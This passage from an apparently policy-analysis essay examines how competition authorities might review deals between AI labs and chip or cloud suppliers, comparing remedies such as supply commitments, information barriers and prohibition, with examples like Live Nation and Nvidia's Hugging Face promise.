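The reviewer needs the supplier's margins on sales to the partner, on sales to the partner's rivals, and on other uses of the same chips. The reviewer also needs the lab's margin on an extra sale, excluding the fixed cost of research. Oxera warned that even full merger simulations are sensitive to seemingly harmless assumptions. The CMA dropped references to particular calculations from its 2021 guidelines because their usefulness depends so much on the case. Internal forecasts of what the merged company would charge are a useful check on any model.

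Outages can help measure diversion between AI models. ICLE cited the TikTok outage of January 2025, when people moved to Instagram, YouTube and other services. When an AI model goes offline, cloud marketplaces and companies that use several models can see where the requests go. But a customer may accept a substitute for an hour that it wouldn't accept for a year, so the reviewer should also look at what happened after price changes and new releases. Many businesses use several models at once, so shifts in spending are more informative than the number of customers who leave.

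The companies should also have to show that their savings depend on the deal. Draft contracts and offers from other investors would help show what the companies would have done without it. ICLE fairly objects that contracts are expensive to negotiate and monitor, and may let one side take advantage of the other. A reviewer therefore shouldn't reject a saving just because some ideal contract could have produced it.

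Even if a saving is real, the companies may not pass it on to customers. Salop's *A Suggested Revision of the 2020 Vertical Merger Guidelines* (2022) proposed that authorities shouldn't assume that customers benefit when a merger removes a double margin. The best evidence would be what the lab did the last time its compute became cheaper. Lower prices, higher usage limits or a better model would all count as benefits to users.

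Rival labs have their own reasons to oppose a deal, and ICLE is right that their objections don't prove harm to consumers. But the labs' records of what the supplier offered them, and when, are easier to check than their opinions.

### Choosing a response

An authority has more choices than allowing a deal or blocking it.

| Response | Case for it | Main objection | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearance | Keeps the funding and any savings | Harm may be hard to reverse | If rivals have good alternatives, serious harm is unlikely |
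| Supply commitments | Protect rivals while letting the deal proceed | Nobody can list every future chip or service | Promise rivals the same timing and terms as the supplier's own lab |
| Information barriers | Protect rivals' plans without separating the businesses | Outsiders can't see what colleagues tell each other | Use separate staff, access logs and an outside auditor |
| Limits on exclusivity | Let the lab use other clouds and chips | The supplier may build less without a guaranteed customer | Allow minimum purchases, but limit their length or their share of the lab's needs |
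| Prohibition | Needs little monitoring | The lab may lose money it needs | Other investors or loans may replace it |
| Later review | Uses evidence of what actually happened | Merged teams and technology are hard to separate | Keep the businesses separate until the review |
| Conduct rules | Also cover harm that doesn't come from a merger | Cases are slow, and many rules cover only dominant firms | Use them alongside merger review |

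### Do promises about behaviour work?

Baker and colleagues reported in 2019 that American authorities acted against only about two vertical mergers a year, and routinely settled by regulating the merged firm's behaviour. Federal authorities were still settling a number of merger cases in 2026, according to Law360's *States Stepping Up Merger Work In First Half Of 2026* (2026).

There is little evidence on how well such promises work. ICLE wrote that information barriers and promises not to discriminate have "a long and effective track record" in vertical mergers, but gave no figures. The FTC judged its own vertical remedies successful in a 2017 review that covered very few of them.

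The Justice Department allowed Ticketmaster to merge with the concert promoter Live Nation in 2010 on condition that the merged company didn't punish venues for using other ticket sellers. In 2019 the department concluded that the company had repeatedly broken this condition, and extended the settlement. In 2024 it sued to break the company up. Venues that depend on a promoter for concerts may be afraid to complain, and a lab that depends on a cloud company for compute could be in the same position.

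Nvidia's promise to keep Hugging Face open to competing chips could become a test case. Bologa reported that European regulators were scrutinising the promise and that ten civil society groups had asked for an investigation of the deal. To enforce the promise, an authority would need a measure, such as the number of days between a new model working on Nvidia's chips and working on AMD's.

How well promises work could matter more to the decision than the starting probability of harm. In the illustrative example, blocking a harmless deal cost 1 and allowing a harmful one cost 3. Suppose a supply commitment costs 0.2 to run and prevents half of any harm. Its expected cost is 0.2 + 1.5p, where p is the chance of harm, so it is the best choice when p is between about 13% and 32%. The reviewers who ended at 17% and 31% would both choose it. If the commitment prevented only a quarter of the harm,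 it would never be the best choice, and they would disagree again.

### When a lab needs the money

The strongest objection to blocking AI deals is that labs need a lot of capital. ICLE argued that the partnerships had increased competition by financing new companies that were short of capital. It also pointed out that investors back start-ups partly because a larger company may buy them later, so blocking one purchase could make it harder for other start-ups to raise money.

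This argument is weaker for Anthropic, which has other funding, than for a smaller lab with only one serious offer. An authority can ask to see any other offers and check whether the investor would still fund the lab without exclusivity or a takeover. If the lab would otherwise close, the authority should compare the deal with a market without that lab. ICLE added that a company in financial trouble may still have a valuable team and technology, which could be lost if it fails.

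### Waiting for better evidence

Studying mergers after they go through has worked in another industry. American courts used to let hospital mergers proceed, partly because they doubted that non-profit hospitals would raise prices. According to Lafontaine and Slade, the FTC then studied completed mergers and used the results to win later cases. An authority that clears an AI deal could require the companies to keep their allocation and pricing records so that it can study the deal's effects. The findings would help it review later deals, even if they came too late to undo the first one.

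Conduct rules also let an authority respond to what a company has done instead of predicting what it might do. ICLE prefers to deal with entrenched market power through the EU's ban on abusing a dominant position and its Digital Markets Act. Such rules can apply when a supplier enters its customers' market without buying anyone, as Arm did. But the ban covers only dominant companies, and Amazon, with about a quarter of the cloud market, probably isn't one. A merger could therefore give Amazon a reason to disadvantage rival labs, and the ban probably wouldn't apply. Nvidia is more likely to be covered, but enforcement is too slow for a lab that needs chips this year. The European Commission took more than six years to decide its case about Google's shopping service.
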